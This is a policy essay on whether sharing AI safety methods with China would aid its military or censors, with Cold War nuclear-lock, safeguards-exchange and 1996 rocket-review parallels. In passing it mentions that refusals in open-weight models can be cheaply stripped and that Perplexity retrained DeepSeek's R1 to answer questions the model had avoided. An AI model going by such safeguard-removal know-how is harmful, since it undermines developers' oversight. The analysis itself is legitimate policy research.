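In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers from several Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They started from an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had little power to enforce them against people who had already downloaded the model.

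ChatBIT was trained on example dialogues, which resembles the first step OpenAI took to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. ChatBIT therefore used a technique that overlaps with alignment research, but the technique was already public and widely used.

Later reports more often concern Chinese models. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI and could carry out support missions on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based planning system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Neither claim shows that the army relies on such systems, and there is no mention in either of help from foreign safety research.

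Chinese military researchers have also used American models to train their own. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents on this practice, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In one paper, members of a PLA intelligence and cyber warfare unit described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. A safety method helped indirectly, since GPT-3.5 could produce usable summaries partly because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. But the unit could use the finished model without knowing how OpenAI had trained it.

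Other teams used distillation to shrink image-recognition models so they could run on drones or other military equipment. This lets a drone keep analysing video when an enemy has cut its communications. Shrinking a model this way is ordinary engineering and requires no alignment method.

### Which methods an army would want

China's military and censors would want different parts of safety research. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the needs Chinese military writers describe and the political rules Chinese developers must follow.

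| Method | Value to an army | Value to a censor |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (working properly despite altered or unfamiliar inputs) | High, because enemies use decoys and jamming | Some, because users disguise forbidden words |
| Anomaly detection | High, because it warns operators when not to trust a system | Low |
| Reliable instruction-following | High | High |
| Reducing flattery | Moderate, mainly for advice to commanders | Low |
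| General testing procedures | Moderate | Some |
| Refusal training | None, and it can get in the way | High |
| Misuse filters | Almost none | High |

Guest and Williams include anomaly detection among their lower-risk subjects. They may be right that it adds little to capability, but it is what a military would need to fix a drone that mistakes ferries for warships. Although much of this research is already public, anyone listing safe topics should still consider whether a method would make an army more willing to use the systems it already has.

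Testing raises a similar difficulty. The writers Bresnick cites say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and that trials are expensive. A better way to decide how much testing is enough would therefore help China's military. Yet Bresnick suggests that the two governments discuss standards for testing military AI, because he thinks such talks could improve mutual understanding and perhaps prevent an arms race. The Pentagon already publishes its general policy on testing autonomous weapons, so repeating it in a meeting would reveal little. Sharing a detailed procedure for testing a targeting system would reveal more.

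Refusal training has no such military value, because an army doesn't want a weapon that declines orders. Teaching Chinese companies to train better refusals would therefore not help the PLA. It wouldn't restrain the PLA either, because refusals are cheap to remove from an open-weight model. In their November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

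### What a censor could use

The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and regulators use it to cover political control. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, released AI safety standards that took effect that November. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, the standards require developers to filter their training data and follow standard methods for labelling it. Developers must also test each model with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions at least once a month.

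The standards list 31 risks. Some match concerns in other countries, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. One body that helped draft the standards also helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and describe democratisation in Taiwan as harmful to national unity.

Chinese regulators want a model to answer some political questions and refuse others. Under a technical document from February 2024, which the standards build on, developers had to prepare one set of questions that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first set and no more than 5 per cent of a sample from the second. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so developers also had to train the model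 to give acceptable answers.

Chinese companies can already make their chatbots meet the government's censorship standards without foreign help. Colville prompted three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models listed none and produced claims that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model listed some programmes but also promoted government initiatives. Companies must satisfy the regulator before they can legally launch a public chatbot in China, and ten of the 17 companies that signed the country's voluntary safety commitments helped with the standards.

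Foreign research could still make censorship easier or less noticeable. Models such as DeepSeek's R1 lose accuracy through refusals, and a more precise way to block one subject without affecting others would reduce that loss. Persona vectors, which can suppress traits such as flattery, might also suppress a tendency to criticise the Communist Party, though this would need testing.

Misuse filters are the safety method that censors could reuse most directly. In January 2025 Anthropic published a way to train these filters on examples of permitted and forbidden text, which a language model generates from a written list of rules. Anthropic wanted to block help with weapons, but a censor could use the same method with a different list. According to AsiaOne, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, similarly used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate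 training data for a program that classifies text for social media monitoring and content moderation.

The same methods can also undo censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity trained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the model had avoided, and released the modified version. But this helps only people who can get that version, and most Chinese users of an approved chatbot can't change how it answers.

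Political control might also affect the army's use of AI. Bresnick told Military Times that Chinese officials fear AI could produce information that contradicts the Party's ideals. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by NBR, an American institute that studies Asia, lists political risk as an obstacle to using AI in military command. If political risk does hold the army back, a method that kept a model loyal to the Party would help the army as well as the censors. But Wang and colleagues found no PLA article specifically about making AI politically reliable. They suggest that the army may assume any model it uses already meets political requirements, which would fit with how well commercial developers have learned to comply.

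### When a rival's reliable weapons are safer

Americans also have reasons to want Chinese military AI to work properly. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, a Chinese warning system mistakes an American exercise for an attack. Chinese commanders might believe the warning and fire first, and Washington would have little time to discover that a software fault had started the fighting. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were coming. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, but the United States would have been safer if the system had worked. Cold War officials made the same argument about locks on nuclear weapons.

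Some Chinese experts agree that unreliable military AI is dangerous for both sides. In the articles Bresnick reviewed, they warn that poorly performing weapons could make war between great powers more likely, and that AI whose reasoning nobody can explain is risky in early warning or nuclear command. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* reports that many of them fear rapid escalation, possibly to nuclear war, but it draws on the same group of articles, so it doesn't provide independent support. Jingdong Yuan (2026) explains that Chinese interest in military AI extends to nuclear command and control, so the subject is not purely theoretical. Biden and Xi's statement of November 2024 leaves nuclear decisions to people, but a faulty AI system could still give them bad advice.

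Reliable weapons can also make a deliberate attack more attractive. Wang and colleagues quote scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology who warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action by a "hegemonic country". The scholars meant the United States, but the argument applies equally to a Chinese government considering an invasion of Taiwan. More reliable drones might prevent an accidental clash and still kill more Americans in a war that Beijing chose to start.

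The balance between these considerations depends largely on whether the army would use a system without the shared method. Let *p* be the chance that it would, and *r* the chance that it would use the system with the method. Sharing reduces the expected number of accidents only if the method cuts the accident rate by more than 1 − *p*/*r*. If *r* is 90 per cent, a cut of just over 11 per cent is enough when *p* is 80 per cent, but the method would have to prevent about 89 per cent of accidents when *p* is 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm that a working weapon could do in a deliberate war.

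The case for sharing is therefore strongest for systems that the PLA will use anyway, and that could start a war if they failed but would do little to help the PLA win one if they worked. A program that checks for false alarms in missile warning data is a good example. The case for withholding is strongest when unreliability is the main thing keeping a useful weapon out of service, as it might be for target recognition or drone swarms. The PLA's quick, cheap trials suggest that it may use some of these systems before they are reliable, which favours sharing. There is also some support for withholding, because PLA Daily's insistence on human authority suggests more caution about letting machines make decisions.

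The public evidence is too limited to settle the question. Chinese authors may not know about the most secret programmes and can't criticise the army freely, and the RAND team could read only the abstracts of some articles. None of these studies describes a Chinese commander who rejected a system because he distrusted it, or one who accepted a system because a foreign safety method had made it reliable. An American official deciding whether to discuss anomaly detection would have to estimate how close the PLA is to using autonomous targeting without it, which would probably require secret intelligence.

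## What earlier safety exchanges between rivals passed on

American officials have faced similar decisions about rivals' nuclear weapons and rockets. They explained coded locks to the Soviet Union and taught Chinese scientists to guard nuclear material, but punished two companies for helping China find out why a rocket had crashed. Participants with a stake in the outcome wrote much of the record, and the best evidence of what leaked is probably still secret.

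### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe. Many of those weapons were on allies' bases, where a mutinous officer or a foreign government might have seized one. The early locks were electromechanical devices that interrupted a circuit the weapon needed to arm.

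Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill as many Americans as one Moscow had ordered. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan. The United States also gave the Soviet Union basic information about the locks' design.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety ideas with its main rival, the Soviet Union, but later held back from China and Pakistan. Part of his answer concerns the technology. An engineer who hears that a weapon should need a code before it arms can design her own lock. She learns almost nothing about the American bomb and doesn't have to describe her own country's.

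Later locks were harder to explain because their designers put them deep inside the weapon, where a thief couldn't cut round them. Anyone who helped a rival fit one would have to discuss how the weapon arms and fires, which is among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets. The rival would have to reveal the same about its own weapons. A written description would probably not be enough, because fitting a lock takes tacit knowledge.

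Ding therefore also considers earlier contact between experts important. American and Soviet scientists had met at the unofficial Pugwash conferences since 1957, and in the 1990s American and Russian laboratories worked together directly on warhead safety. RAND thinks a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing the locks with China and Pakistan, although other circumstances favoured sharing them. It argues that even modest contact now could make it possible to cooperate with China on AI later.

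The Chinese case fits this explanation only partly. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site and brought back a request for help with PALs. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, the Energy Department refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reason looks weak, because the treaty mainly bans helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and China is a nuclear power under the treaty. Los Alamos scientists then spent more than a decade getting to know their Chinese counterparts, but Washington still didn't share PALs. Law and politics probably mattered at least as much as unfamiliarity.

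The treaty was a bigger obstacle with Pakistan because it doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered sharing PALs with Pakistan but decided against it, mainly on legal grounds, The New York Times reported in 2007. Some officials also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the technology. The Pakistanis feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their arsenal. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on less sensitive help, such as training and detection equipment.

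No public evidence suggests that the American description helped Soviet engineers build better weapons. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but outsiders can't tell how much the American example influenced this. Refusing China may have kept American designs secret but made little difference to Chinese safety. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues suspected by 1994 that Russia had already helped China with locks (PALs).

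### Guarding nuclear material in China

Hecker visited China twice in 1994. The Soviet Union had collapsed less than three years earlier, leaving poorly guarded nuclear material behind, and he wanted to know whether China had the same problem. At a civilian institute in Beijing he found security practices that were "lax or non-existent". He and his colleagues also concluded that China relied more on careful handling of its weapons than on safe design. If a weapon's conventional explosive went off by accident, for example, the design did not seem to rule out a nuclear explosion.

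Hecker's Chinese hosts wanted broad cooperation, including on lasers, shock waves and computational physics, and showed particular interest in weapons safety. He favoured starting with basic science and moving towards sensitive subjects as trust grew. But the State Department limited the exchanges to non-proliferation and safeguards, the methods for checking that nobody has diverted nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised the programme because Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

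The two sides held five major workshops in the first two years. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and counting nuclear material. This subject suited rivals because people can guard and weigh plutonium without knowing how to make a bomb from it.

The visits also gave Americans a close look at China's weapons laboratories, though the Chinese hosts controlled what they saw. A Los Alamos group had toured several of the sites in 1990. In October 1994 Hu Side, the head of the Chinese weapons academy, received the Los Alamos delegation in Mianyang. That same week the academy tested a nuclear device at a distant site. Hecker didn't know about the test at the time. According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, it demonstrated the key principles of China's second generation of warheads.

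The programme collapsed over an espionage scandal. In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had information on seven American warheads, including details of the W-88, which American submarines carry. Congress set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox in June 1998 to investigate satellite launches, then extended the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories that October, according to CISAC's *The Cox Committee Report*. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use parts of it in its next long-range missiles.

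A separate panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed some of this. It found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its work by showing its designers which approaches to concentrate on. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It saw no sign yet that the theft had changed the weapons China deployed. A group of Stanford scholars was harsher about the Cox report, finding that it got some important facts wrong and drew conclusions the evidence didn't justify.

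Nobody has shown that the warhead secrets came from Los Alamos, or that they passed through the exchanges. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the laboratory, and Los Alamos fired him in March 1999. Prosecutors accused him of moving restricted files to an insecure computer but never of giving them to China. After nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still calls Lee's security violations egregious.

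Another case shows that a visiting scientist can give away secrets by talking. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that he had told Chinese scientists classified information about using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. The conversation took place in Beijing in 1985, nine years before the two governments approved the safeguards programme. The Cox committee therefore warned that even strictly limited exchanges gave Chinese scientists a chance to meet American weapons experts outside the official sessions.

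China also learned a great deal that wasn't secret. Hecker, who defends the exchanges, writes that Chinese visitors were "much more after the 'how' rather than the 'what'", meaning they wanted to understand how Americans organised research. The weapons academy later rebuilt itself on the American model, with more basic science, its own graduate school, and computer simulations checked against experiments. Scientists who had studied or worked in the United States brought back much of this knowledge, and Americans had openly described their approach. The safeguards workshops can have contributed only a small part, but security measures would not have kept visitors from seeing how a good laboratory works.

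The clearest gains were in civilian security. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved the protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker believes that cooperation improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he admits that Americans can't be sure how much the military side adopted, because they lost direct contact with it after the Cox report. He helped create the programme, so his more cautious judgement is safer to rely on.

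China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories in 1999. In 2004 Chinese officials offered to resume if Washington stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The Bush administration could accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because too many of its officials believed the Cox report. Chinese weapons scientists meanwhile kept working with Russian laboratories. According to Hecker, Russian sources describe a lot of joint science relevant to nuclear weapons and hardly any work on security. Ending the American exchange therefore left China with a partner that was apparently less interested in making China's arsenal safe.

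Even civilian cooperation has since declined. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has disrupted official contact on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met unofficially outside Beijing in July 2026, at a training centre their governments had jointly opened ten years earlier.

### The rocket crash of 1996

On 15 February 1996 a new Chinese rocket, the Long March 3B, tipped over as it left its launch tower and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. The crash destroyed a village and Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while others estimated about 100. China had already lost two satellites made by another American company, Hughes, during launches in 1992 and 1995. Hughes employees investigated both failures, and their work led to allegations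 that they had passed on technology, according to the U.S. House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*.

Insurers demanded that outside experts review China's investigation of the 1996 crash. China's state launch company asked Wah Lim, a senior manager at Loral, to lead the review. He recruited several retired experts and engineers from Loral, Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing. Loral had licences for the launch but not for an accident investigation, and no American official attended the meetings.

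The Chinese engineers blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the guidance unit, which tracks the rocket's orientation. The reviewers objected that this did not fully explain the data the rocket sent back in flight. They named two other possible faults and recommended tests for all three. When the Chinese engineers ran the tests, they ruled out their own explanation and traced the crash to a faulty amplifier in a different part of the unit.

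The reviewers also gave more general advice, recommending stricter quality control, tougher tests of the electronics, and backups for parts whose failure could destroy the rocket. If a part fails on one flight in 20, the part and an independent backup with the same failure rate will both fail on only one flight in 400.

Loral sent the report to China in May 1996 before any American official had seen it. A Pentagon export analyst learned of this a few days later from a trade newspaper. The Pentagon concluded that Loral and Hughes had committed a "serious export control violation" by providing a defence service without a licence. In 1998 a review by several agencies found that the report may have helped China find the fault sooner and could make its rockets more reliable. The agencies worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western experts diagnose a failure, because they could use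 the same approach on any rocket or missile.

Making missiles more reliable increases a country's military capability, even if nobody has explained how to make them fly further or carry a larger warhead. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and 80 per cent of them work. If better quality control raises that to 90 per cent, the country has ten more working missiles. At the old reliability, it would have had to build 12 or 13 more to get the same result.

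Loral said that its staff had acted in good faith and that any harm was minimal. Hughes denied making an unauthorised export. Loral settled with the government in January 2002 and paid a $14 million fine, while Hughes's penalty was $32 million, according to Hecker. Because both companies settled, no court decided whether their advice had improved a Chinese missile.

Beijing denied that American experts had led its engineers to the fault, but the order of events makes the denial hard to believe. It is much less certain that the advice helped China's missiles. The Cox committee judged that China could adapt this guidance system for a future long-range missile, but would probably choose a better one if it had one. Long March rockets flew without a failure from October 1996 until August 2009, which suggests that they had become more reliable. But China also tightened its own quality control after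 the crashes, so the improvement can't all be due to American advice, and results from military missiles are secret.

Congress responded in 1998 by moving commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons. American manufacturers complained that the change lost them foreign customers, and a European competitor began selling satellites without American parts. Congress let the government relax the rule in 2013, except for exports to China.

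### How far the cases carry over to AI

Early PALs were safe to explain because the lock was separate from the bomb. Some AI safeguards are similarly separate from the model. For example, a company could describe a rule requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's parameters without revealing how the model works. Alignment training is more like the later locks because it changes the model itself, and an engineer can't explain in detail how to do it well without explaining how to train a model. Verification may develop as PALs did, because a tamper-resistant recorder inside an advanced chip could be as hard to discuss as a lock inside a warhead.

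Moscow and Washington also had an unusual shared interest in the locks, since both wanted to keep Soviet weapons away from thieves and rogue officers. The closest equivalent in AI is protecting a powerful model's parameters from theft, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have them. But many Chinese developers publish their parameters, so better security would protect only the models they keep closed.

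Software spreads much more easily than hardware. Soviet engineers had to build a lock for every weapon they wanted to protect, while a developer can use the same safety code in all its models with almost no extra work. If an American shares a useful method by mistake, it can spread just as easily. But American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the start, whereas researchers publish much of their work on AI, so an AI engineer is more likely than a weapons scientist to be repeating what her listeners could already read.

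That openness leaves AI engineers with less guidance than nuclear scientists had about what they can't discuss. The nuclear scientists had detailed classification rules and security officers, while an AI engineer has her employer's confidentiality policy and export rules that may not mention the technique in question. American organisers of a technical exchange would therefore need to list the forbidden details themselves and have someone check presentations against the list, as the government's supervisors could do for the laboratory exchanges.

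The crash investigation is most relevant to the planned channel for AI incidents. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American network and the company asked for help, American engineers could describe what the agent did without revealing much. If they also listed possible causes and tests to distinguish between them, they would be repeating what Lim's team did in 1996. The company would learn why its agent had failed, and perhaps a better way to find faults in later ones. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that the channel is for warnings and that any help with diagnosis needs separate approval.

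Civilian and military products may overlap more in AI than in rocketry. A rocket and a missile can share a guidance unit, but a customer service chatbot and an army's planning software can run on the same model, so a repair to that model would improve both. However, outside advice should add less now than it did in 1996, when the Chinese engineers had settled on the wrong explanation. Today's leading Chinese developers build models only about half a year behind the best American ones, and they would probably find most faults without help.

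The 1996 review took place for commercial reasons, not as a planned safety exchange. The insurers wanted to limit their losses, and Loral needed to decide whether to launch another satellite on a Chinese rocket. American companies that depend on Chinese open-weight models have a similar reason to help repair them. If Airbnb's engineers found a flaw in Qwen, they might well tell Alibaba how to fix it. Officials who watched only the government dialogue would miss such advice, although it might be more detailed than anything said there.

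Americans could also learn from the less technical contact that RAND prefers. All three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, while the United States was still discussing the idea. But the laboratory exchanges collapsed over secrets that nobody has traced to them, even though they had a narrow subject and close supervision. The American accusations of distillation in September 2026 could end an AI exchange in the same way. If both sides kept an agreed record of what they had shared, officials could at least check whether the exchange was to blame.
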